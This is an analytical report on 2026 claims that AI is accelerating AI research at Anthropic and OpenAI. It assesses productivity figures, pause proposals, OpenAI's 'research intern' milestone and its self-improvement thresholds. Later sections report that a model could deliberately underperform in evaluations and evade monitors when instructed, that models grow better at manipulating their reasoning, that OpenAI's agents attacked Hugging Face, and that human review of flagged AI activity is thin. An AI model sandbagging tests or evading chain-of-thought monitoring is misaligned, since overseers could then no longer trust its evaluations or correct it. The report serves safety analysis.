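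The report gives no date for this, and its timeline puts the last stage in "20XX?". A month earlier, Clark had forecast a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). That number would have been more useful to the report's readers than "sooner than most institutions are prepared for", because later events can show that it was badly calibrated.

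Clark said in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* that the company wanted to "give people a sense of what's coming" and to reach lawmakers before they started hearing about the idea in earnest. Clark thought the big story was that AI progress would speed up in the coming years.

### Five figures and their caveats

The argument rests mainly on five figures. Favaro and Clark qualified all of them, but put some of the most important qualifications in footnotes.

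| Figure | Caveat in the main text | Caveat only in a footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80 percent of merged code | None | The method misses some of Claude's code, so the share may be too low |
| Engineers merge 8 times as much code | Almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity | None |
| Staff estimate 4 times as much output | The true gain was "somewhat lower" | Many may not have thought carefully, and developers can overestimate such gains |
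| Claude sped up a training task 52 times | People fixed the goal and the measure in advance | The number depends on the starting code and is not a real-world training speedup |
| Claude chose a better next step in 64 percent of cases | Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen poorly | Where the human had chosen well, Claude won only about 20 percent |

The main text is also inconsistent about the quality of Claude's code. Favaro and Clark write that Anthropic's staff do not fully agree, but that many believe Claude's code is now roughly as good as human code. A highlighted sentence a little further down, which people skimming the page will see, presents this view as fact and does not mention the disagreement.

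### Lines of code

The 80 percent figure is Claude's share of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. That share was in the low single digits before the company launched its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025. The measure counts a line that an engineer dictated almost word for word the same as one that Claude came up with on its own, so it is weak evidence of who made the decisions.

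The 80 percent figure is still better than the one Anthropic's leaders had been using. Dario Amodei had said publicly that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic that AI wrote 90 percent of the code. When the interviewer, Marc Benioff, asked whether that meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that the company-wide claim was false at the time. According to the June footnote, the leaders' estimate included scripts and experimental code, while the 80 percent covers only production code. By November, Claude was writing more than 90 percent of production code too, according to the AI safety organisation Apollo Research's report *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026).

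The report gives the eightfold figure two different baselines. Its opening says that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did "from 2021-2025". Its body says that the typical engineer in the second quarter of 2026 merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024, so the choice among those early years makes no difference. Including 2025 does, because output had reached 2.5 times the old level by the last quarter of that year, according to an analysis by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026). If output climbed steadily during 2025, an engineer who merged eight times as much as in 2024 merged only about seven times the average for 2021 to 2025. The discrepancy is small, but it shows that nobody had settled the wording of the report's most quotable number. *RSI Is the New AGI* added a third baseline, the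 first quarter of 2023.

The word "typical" is also doubtful because, as Kwa explains, the figure is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months. A few engineers who each run dozens of AI agents could raise that average far above the median engineer's gain.

### What faster coding does to the whole

Favaro and Clark mention Amdahl's law near the end of the report but don't apply it to their own numbers. The law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, gives the speedup of a whole process when one part of it gets faster. If that part takes a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

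Suppose a project needs five days of coding and five days of other work, such as planning, meetings and waiting for results. If coding becomes eight times faster, it takes 0.625 days, and the whole project takes 5.625 days instead of ten, which is about 1.8 times faster. The same coding speedup would make the whole project four times faster only if coding had originally taken about 86 percent of the time.

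"When AI builds itself" describes human code review as a new bottleneck at Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic later found that Claude's sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for a person to respond.

However, the example assumes that a project always needs the same amount of code. On that assumption, a team that works 1.8 times faster also merges 1.8 times as much code, not eight times as much. So most of the extra code at Anthropic must be code that nobody would have written before. Favaro and Clark give examples, including more than 800 fixes that Claude shipped in April 2026. These cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought they would have taken a person four years. A fair estimate of the overall gain depends on how much this extra code is worth.

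Kwa tries to estimate it with a standard model from economics. If coding took a share *β* of researchers' time before AI, and they now produce *M* times as much code, their total output rises by a factor of *M* to the power *β*. If coding took half their time and they now produce eight times as much code, the factor is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This is higher than Amdahl's 1.8 because the model allows researchers to replace other work with code that is now faster to write. For example, they might run ten quick experiments instead of thinking for a week about which one to run. The model also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, so they would not write so much code unless it was useful.

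Kwa acknowledges that both assumptions could fail. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (uncertainty range 1.2 to 2.6). Correcting for this lowers the estimate to about 2. People may also write code because it has become fun, or build tools that hardly help, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. However, Kwa doesn't count any speedup from AI outside coding, which would raise the estimate. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and warns that others at METR disagree.

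### The fourfold estimate

Anthropic's other evidence on productivity is self-reported uplift, employees' own estimates of how much more they produce with AI. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing around four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Favaro and Clark thought the true gain was somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible because it fitted their other observations.

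*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) gives a well-known reason to be careful with such answers. It reports a randomised trial, run for METR, with 16 programmers and 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers had an average of five years' experience on the projects they worked on. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they actually took 19 percent longer with AI.

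These programmers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated theirs by the same factor, their actual gain would be about 2.7 times, not four. This is only an illustration, since the two groups used different tools a year apart and nobody has measured the error at Anthropic. But the programmers in the trial were experts who had just finished the work, and they still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

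The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time taken by 18 percent for the returning programmers and by 4 percent for the new ones, though both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR considered these results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those METR asked were holding back tasks that they did not want to risk doing without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed the cases in which AI helped most, and METR thought the true speedup was probably larger.

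So we can no longer use the 2025 trial to estimate how much AI helps programmers. It is still good evidence that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and the later trial doesn't overturn this.

A survey can also mislead by measuring speed when the company wants to know about value. Suppose a researcher uses AI to spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken two days. The work went many times faster, but without AI the researcher would have skipped the dashboard and lost little. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold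 gain in value. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so this sample also has problems. METR's advice to AI companies is still sound. They should ask about value, define the question carefully, and preferably survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work. Anthropic's question avoids part of the dashboard problem by specifying projects that staff would have worked on anyway, but it still relies on people imagining a month without AI.

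METR (2026) also examined 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff, and used an AI judge to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated speedup ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. That range covers only tasks the staff chose to give to Claude, so it is closer to an upper bound on the overall speedup than an estimate of it.

### What outsiders think the true figure is

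Anthropic first published the fourfold estimate in April, in the system card for Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that the company had explained neither what it meant by productivity nor how seriously it took the survey. Taken literally, a fourfold gain means Anthropic would be equally happy if its staff lost all access to AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. A gain that large would have alarmed the author, whose median forecast for fully automated coding would move from four years away to 1.3. The author guessed, with low confidence, that the gain was about 1.55-fold.

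Even a true fourfold gain would not make AI progress four times faster, because research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster staff don't create. Redwood's author estimates that if staff become *u* times faster and computing power stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of *u*^0.55. About a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs rather than from research, so the overall pace becomes ⅔ × *u*^0.55 + ⅓ times the current pace. The formula is a rough guess, but it allows the competing estimates to be compared on one scale.

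| Source of the estimate | Gain in staff output | Pace of AI progress under Redwood's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 1.55 times | About 1.2 times |
| Kwa | 2.5 times | About 1.4 times |
| Median in Anthropic's poll | 4 times | About 1.8 times |

None of these reaches Anthropic's formal threshold of a doubling, though Pistillo and colleagues cite a METR finding from November that comes close for well-specified tasks. The outside estimates vary widely, but they indicate that Anthropic's staff had gained a good deal from AI by the spring of 2026 and that four times is probably too high. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also lists the fourfold figure among the best evidence for acceleration but calls it likely overstated.

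By June, Anthropic had addressed part of Redwood's complaint. The report states the question more clearly than the April system card did and refers readers to a later system card for the survey's method.

### Experiments and judgement

Coding speed is weak evidence of whether Claude could run a laboratory. To assess that, Favaro and Clark turn to research, where they distinguish carrying out an experiment from deciding which one to do.

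The 52-fold speedup belongs to the first kind of work. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

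The comparison between models is informative because they all started from the same code. Mythos Preview's version ran about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's. The 52-fold speedup is much less informative on its own, because very inefficient starting code leaves room for enormous gains, and experts have already spent years working on Anthropic's real training code. AlphaEvolve's 23 percent gain on one operation cut Gemini's training time by only 1 percent. Anthropic warns in a footnote against reading the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speedup, but its main text calls Claude "superhuman" at this part of research.

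At least one prominent reader missed the footnote. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) told readers of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that Claude could run its own operating code 52 times faster than eleven months before. This misstates both what became faster and the starting point.

A project on AI safety came closer to independent research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question, roughly whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. Favaro and Clark acknowledge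 in the main text that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

The 64 percent figure is the report's main evidence on judgement, and the easiest to misread. Anthropic reviewed real sessions from early 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It selected 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work so far, and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

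Testing only the researchers' wrong turns favours the model, as Anthropic concedes in the main text. The judge also knew that the researcher's idea had gone badly, while nobody had tried the model's. To check the judge for bias, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. The models won only about 20 percent of the time, so the judge probably didn't simply prefer Claude's suggestions. At these win rates, Claude would beat the researchers across all their decisions only if more than two-thirds were wrong turns. Nobody has published the real proportion, but it is hard to believe that Anthropic's researchers go wrong that often.

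The improvement from 51 to 64 percent is the useful part, because both models faced the same kind of test. It suggests that Claude is getting better at spotting when a session is heading the wrong way. Within about three months, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reported that Mythos Preview "beat humans 64% of the time" at research decisions. It didn't mention how Anthropic chose the moments, which readers of a research paper would have wanted to know.

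Anthropic has since published a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "led." According to Pistillo and colleagues, that share rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent by August. They warn that companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and deployment to AI. Their own account doesn't support this, since they also report that people still make the consequential decisions to proceed or stop, and that Anthropic found no measured part of the work in which Claude was fully autonomous.

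### Too alarming, or not alarming enough

In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of something close to a "bait and switch". He argued that the company was trying to frighten people about losing control of AI when it had shown only faster coding "entirely under human control". But he also described the progress as real and thought the case for slowing down deserved consideration.

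The dispute is partly about the term "recursive self-improvement." Marcus uses it for a useful coding tool, which he agrees exists, while Anthropic uses it for a system that builds its successor alone, which it agrees does not exist. They mainly disagree about whether such tools will lead to such a system. Marcus thinks general intelligence will need new ideas. Favaro and Clark reply that big ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does well. They argue that each researcher will direct far more work than before even if Claude never learns to choose good problems.

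Their reply is a good reason to expect faster progress, but not necessarily progress that keeps getting faster. Whether it keeps getting faster depends on how much each improvement adds to the next. Good's argument left that open, and the report gives no estimate of it. Favaro and Clark include a scenario in which the trend stalls for lack of computing power, energy or judgement, but they consider it unlikely because nothing they can measure has slowed yet.

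Marcus's claim about human control has also become less accurate since June. According to Pistillo and colleagues, by late summer Anthropic's automated monitors were flagging roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people reviewed about 50 of them. They argue that people could lose control of AI well before it can build its own successor, simply because companies delegate more work than anyone can check.

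Other critics questioned the significance of the evidence or the company's motives. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa of Bentley University said that more AI-written code showed the technology was helpful, not that it had made "a great leap". Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech wrote that the big companies were all joining a "hype train". Anthropic did not respond when the magazine asked about the charge that it had overstated its systems' abilities. *RSI Is the New AGI* reported that Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School saw some marketing in Anthropic's report but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

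Goldstein, by contrast, thought Anthropic was "absolutely right" to issue a warning but had understated the risks and the difficulty of controlling them. He listed dangers missing from the report, including biological weapons that no human has imagined and AI systems that communicate in ways people cannot follow. He also predicted that the time between innovations would shrink from months to seconds. He offered no evidence for this, and it conflicts with the report's view that computing power would set the pace even if AI did all the research. Even if new code may take only seconds to write, the new model still has to be trained. His complaint about China is much stronger. The report discusses an agreement among laboratories "in multiple countries" but never names China, whose consent would be hardest to get.

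### The offer to pause

Favaro and Clark wrote that slowing AI development to allow more time to deal with its implications "would likely be a good thing" if it could work. They wanted the world to have the option of a slowdown or a temporary pause. If other developers at or near the frontier verifiably stopped, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause".

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, gave the conditions accurately, but the headline described Anthropic as urging "a global pause on development". In June, the company had not asked anyone to stop. It had said what it expected to do if a verification system existed, and none did. Its wording, "We expect that we would", was also a forecast rather than a promise.

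Verification is the hardest condition. Favaro and Clark cite the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that rivals can check on each other, but add that such arrangements took decades to build. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. A company that secretly continued while the others stopped could take the lead, so each has a reason to cheat and to suspect the others. An agreement would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Goldstein thinks it would require physical monitoring of the chip supply chain, where the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates manufacturing. This is more practical than anything the report suggests, because chips are much harder to hide than software.

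Giansiracusa did not believe the offer was sincere, and saw "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk, for one, would never agree. David Sacks mocked it on X: "you want the government to save us from... you". According to Outlook Business, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall found the proposal less far-fetched than it would have seemed not long before. *RSI Is the New AGI* called even a temporary pause a bad idea that would encourage people with unrealistic fears.

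Anthropic's record gives some support to the sceptics. In February it dropped its pledge never to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Nolan recalls that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said then that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". The company also filed confidentially to sell shares the week before the report appeared. But the June offer is consistent with Kaplan's remark, since both times Anthropic refused to stop alone, arguing that a pause by one company would only change which company was ahead.

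AI companies have options between stopping alone and waiting for a treaty. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), proposed that the company with the best model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. Howard thought the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", but a rival could still advance it by using the model to build a better one. Howard does not want a slowdown, and made the proposal to show that Anthropic was not acting on its own argument. He has a point, because Anthropic could have limited its own use of Claude for research without anyone else's consent. "When AI builds itself" does not discuss this option.

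Outsiders can check only the unconditional parts of the offer. Anthropic undertook to research how a pause could be verified, to bring together governments, researchers and rival companies in the following months, and to publish the results. Support for slowing down grew within the industry that summer. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pistillo and colleagues cite both. Anthropic released its next models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November.

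## OpenAI's automated research intern

Anthropic's June report gave no date for AI that builds its own successor, but OpenAI had already set dates for two steps towards it. On a livestream in October 2025, Sam Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, the company announced that it had met the first goal.

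### The goal in October 2025

Altman offered the goals as an alternative to arguing about AGI. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that he would rather build such a researcher and describe it than look for a definition of AGI that pleased everybody. He hedged the first date, saying "we think it is plausible that by September of next year" OpenAI would have the intern, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

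The word "intern" suggests a supervised junior worker, but it doesn't specify how long a task the system can handle, how often it succeeds or how much help it needs. Accounts of the goal also differed. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted the intern to speed up human research significantly, and the 2028 system to run research projects on its own. In March 2026, *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, which drew on MIT Technology Review, described an intern that would run experiments autonomously, analyse data and make small scientific discoveries. S5 Labs' *OpenAI's Path to Autonomous AI Researchers* (2026) described one that would tackle specific research problems independently from start to finish.

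By July, OpenAI's staff were hinting that they were close to having an automated research intern. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

### What OpenAI counted as an intern

The September announcement, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), says the company reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defines a research intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

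A well-defined task, such as finding out why a training run crashed, has a clear goal and a way to tell when the work is finished. Agents seem to be weaker at tasks that are much less well defined, such as deciding which of twenty ideas deserves a month of computing time. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an outside evaluation in which open-ended research remained challenging for frontier agents. The evaluators call this finding tentative and disclose that they are known for a particular position on self-improvement. OpenAI's own data also suggest that agents are weaker at open-ended work. The company sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total.

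"Under human direction" means that people assign the work and may step in. OpenAI adds that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. This is a weaker claim than the one in the March accounts, which used the words "autonomously" and "independently". Those accounts were other people's summaries, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI lowered its standard.

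The "few days" refer to the time a skilled person would need, and an agent may be much faster. "Including" means only that some of the tasks are this long. "Can carry out" doesn't specify a success rate, so a system could arguably meet the definition whether it finished one in ten three-day tasks or nine in ten.

Some press coverage played down OpenAI's claim, and some played it up. *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* (Cawley, 2026) described the intern as doing "menial tasks", which undersells work that takes a skilled researcher days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security) emphasised where the work might lead. OpenAI invited that reading by presenting its data as a snapshot of progress towards RSI, an abbreviation it did not spell out. Willison (2026) noticed the omission and suggested that RSI was OpenAI's "new AGI".

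### Use and results

Most of the figures in the September post show how much OpenAI's researchers use agents. Only a few show what the agents achieved.

| Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday | Use: how long agents run |
| More than $600 a day for the median researcher, and more than $7,000 at the 90th percentile | Use: computing at the prices customers pay |
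| Record number of experiments per active experimenter | Activity |
| Fewer requests for technical help from colleagues | Results, indirectly |
| Rising success rates on delegated tasks | Results, as judged by an AI classifier |

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for about 25 hours for every eight hours of human work, which is possible because researchers run several at once. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the human total. Because the figure counts only running time, an agent that spends a day on a fruitless search adds as much as one that spends the day fixing a serious bug, and an agent that does a day's work in ten minutes adds almost nothing. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace.

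The spending figures have the same weakness. They also show that use is uneven, with a researcher at the 90th percentile spending more than ten times as much as the median researcher. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress. In August it reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI acknowledges that the company also had much more computing power by then. AInauten's *Research acceleration* objects that running more experiments in parallel doesn't show that the results are better.

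Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in a main technical support channel also fell, and OpenAI knew of no shift to another channel staffed by people. This decline in requests for help is fairly persuasive evidence, because researchers would be unlikely to stop asking their colleagues unless they were getting usable answers elsewhere. But it only concerns troubleshooting, which is a small part of an intern's job.

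The success rates are the most direct evidence. An AI classifier looked at researchers' sessions with agents, estimated how long a person would have needed for each task, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier found uncertain, which could distort the rates considerably. If 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 40 failed and 20 were unclear, the published rate would be 50 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent.

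Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. These are the longest tasks whose results OpenAI describes in the text, but the definition of the intern includes tasks of several days.

OpenAI called its measurements preliminary and warned that overall progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics", as Amdahl's law would predict.

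### The November follow-up

On November 18, OpenAI published a second post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). It reports the share of tasks that agents complete without human help, which was the most important information missing from the September announcement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for tasks of two lengths.

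| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March | Completed unaided, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones within seven months. These percentages apply only to tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) includes this limit in its summary but not in its headline. Researchers presumably keep back some tasks they expect an agent to fail, so the rate for all research tasks of the same length is probably lower. The success rate will also understate the agents' progress if researchers give them harder work as they improve.

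The average also hides large differences between types of work. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put this contrast in the headline and also reported OpenAI's statement that humans are "still central to AI development". The agents are useful for monitoring experiments, but people still have to write most of the difficult code.

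Neither range of task length reaches "a few days", so the November figures don't test the September claim directly. The curve METR uses for its time horizons allows a rough extrapolation. It assumes that the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), shrink by a constant factor each time task length doubles. In October the odds were 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, for tasks of about three hours, and 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, for tasks of about six hours, so each doubling multiplies the odds by about 0.63. A three-day task takes 24 working hours, which is two doublings from six hours, so the odds fall to about 0.21, a success rate of roughly 18 percent. The same calculation for March gives about 4 percent.

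Two points are far too few to determine such a curve, and the true rate could be quite different. Still, the figures suggest that agents could complete some multi-day tasks alone in autumn 2026 but failed at most of them. This supports the most modest reading of the September claim.

However, the definition allows human direction, so it does not require unaided success. If people had still stepped in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, the success rate with help would have been above 70 percent. A supervisor would not call an intern a failure for needing correction once or twice a day. To settle the matter, OpenAI would need to publish the success rate for tasks of two to four days and how often people had to intervene.

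The follow-up also sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs. Two of the three outputs, lines of code changed and experiments run, are counts of activity. The third, an index of capability, is closer to the purpose of the research, but it could rise because of more computing power as easily as because of better agents. Udinmwen highlighted one of the inputs, the spending of the heaviest users, which reached $23,000 a day.

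### Below the "High" threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also sets two formal thresholds for self-improvement, meaning an AI system's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable.

| Threshold | When a model reaches it | What OpenAI must then do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Its impact equals giving each OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline | Apply security controls that meet the High standard |
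| Critical | It can fully automate AI research and development, as shown by either of two indicators | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard |

The first indicator for OpenAI's Critical threshold is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The second is improving models by a generation in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3 in four weeks.

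If "several months" means four, OpenAI could produce about four generations of models before the second indicator confirmed that it had reached Critical. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls the threshold too permissive and proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's 50 percent time horizon, measured by an independent body, passes two months. Independent measurement would be a clear improvement, but a two-month horizon would be hard to measure because METR has too few very long tasks.

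OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, three days before announcing the intern. The same day, Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". The system card rates the model Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. On self-improvement, it states that "Astra does not reach our High threshold".

OpenAI gives the results of five tests. The most relevant uses 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra scored 32 out of 41 (78.05 percent). OpenAI describes this as a meaningful improvement over its previous model but below the score it treats as an indication of High. In another test, Astra has to speed up the training of a small language model. The best human solution scores 72.38 percent, which means it trains the model in about 28 percent of the original time. Astra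 did better than its predecessor, but OpenAI cautions that the task doesn't show an ability to run training at full scale.

The debugging test is the best public evidence for the claim about tasks that take a few days. It is limited because every bug in it has a known solution and debugging is only one research skill. But it uses real work from OpenAI's laboratories, and some of that work took skilled people days.

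The formal rating and the public milestone are compatible, because an intern is junior to a mid-career engineer, but they give readers different impressions of AI self-improvement. According to the framework, a High rating suggests that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate", so a reader of the card would conclude that this acceleration was still below the level that concerns OpenAI. In the September post, OpenAI reports a broad internal impression that agents are already "meaningfully accelerating research progress", which would lead a reader to conclude that the acceleration was well under way.

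OpenAI defines the High threshold by a model's impact on its researchers but tests for it by giving the model tasks. The self-improvement section of the card contains no estimate of how much more researchers get done than in 2024. OpenAI had relevant data on usage, code and experiments, and published some of it three days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that other models also played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company.

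OpenAI was also less cautious about self-improvement than about biology. It treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution and notes that further laboratory studies may change this conclusion, but it states without a similar caveat that the model is below the self-improvement threshold. Outside organisations tested Astra's abilities in biology and cybersecurity, but the section on self-improvement describes no outside test. The critic of OpenAI's red line had found the same omission in the card for GPT-5.5.

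Under the framework, a High rating for self-improvement requires only High security controls, which Astra's biology rating already required. The framework therefore gives little reason to suspect that OpenAI kept the self-improvement rating low to avoid new duties. A Critical rating would have added duties, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that Astra was near it.

### "An Alien Mind"

Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist who had announced the goal, published *An Alien Mind* on the day OpenAI reached it. He wrote that he had "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, based on "internal results" that he did not describe. He feared that nobody was prepared for the consequences of a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence.

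Pachocki's main concern was that OpenAI is losing its best way of checking what its models are up to. Reasoning models write out their thinking in words, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing what a model writes there, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions, and then it monitors the text. Pachocki gave three reasons why this is becoming less reliable:

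1. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line it wanted to keep.
2. Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
3. Models are becoming much more capable even without written reasoning.

OpenAI's system card supports him, reporting that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers instructed it to evade the monitors. This matters for the thresholds too, because a company relies on test scores to decide that a model is below High. Astra was following instructions in those tests, and OpenAI found it better aligned overall than the previous model, so the result doesn't show that it held back on the self-improvement tests. But it does mean that monitoring would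 be a weaker safeguard if a later model did.

Pachocki also explained why OpenAI is pursuing self-improvement despite the danger. He believes it is the only way to stay at the frontier, and that powerful, aligned AI will be necessary for defence against other AIs. He called this the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, but warned against using it as "an excuse for recklessness". He did not think greatly accelerating the research was the right choice for the field as a whole.

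He concluded that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed. He wanted governments to turn policies such as the Preparedness Framework into requirements for continued development, which outside auditors, public agencies or international bodies could enforce.

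*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) put both the milestone and the warning in its headline. In *An Alien Mind*, published on Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz praised Pachocki's essay as an excellent warning and called Astra's lack of monitorability alarming. The essay is hard to dismiss as advertising, because Pachocki told customers and regulators that one of his company's main safety tools was becoming less effective. He was much less specific about what OpenAI would do, writing that it would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but naming no result that would trigger this.

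The milestone post contains the best evidence on what such a slowdown might achieve. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7 it imposed further restrictions on Astra. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI had slowed work on one class of model while its research programme carried on, so a pledge to slow down would have to specify how much computing power it covers.

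### Setting, defining and grading the goal

OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and decided that it had succeeded. It also sells the agents whose usefulness it was measuring, as AInauten pointed out. The timing makes this worse, because OpenAI gave the definition it used for grading in the same post as the grade. The post doesn't set a minimum success rate or a limit on human help, so it is difficult to name a result in September that would have forced the company to admit failure.

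There is still a good case for the target. Setting a public date obliged OpenAI to report in September 2026, even if only to say it was late, which Altman's statements about AGI had never done. The announcement also included data that outsiders could use to challenge it, such as the high rate of human intervention, and two months later OpenAI published the 25 percent success rate for serving code. AInauten also made this point, noting that the debate had previously relied on anecdotes. OpenAI has gone further and argued that the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards RSI.

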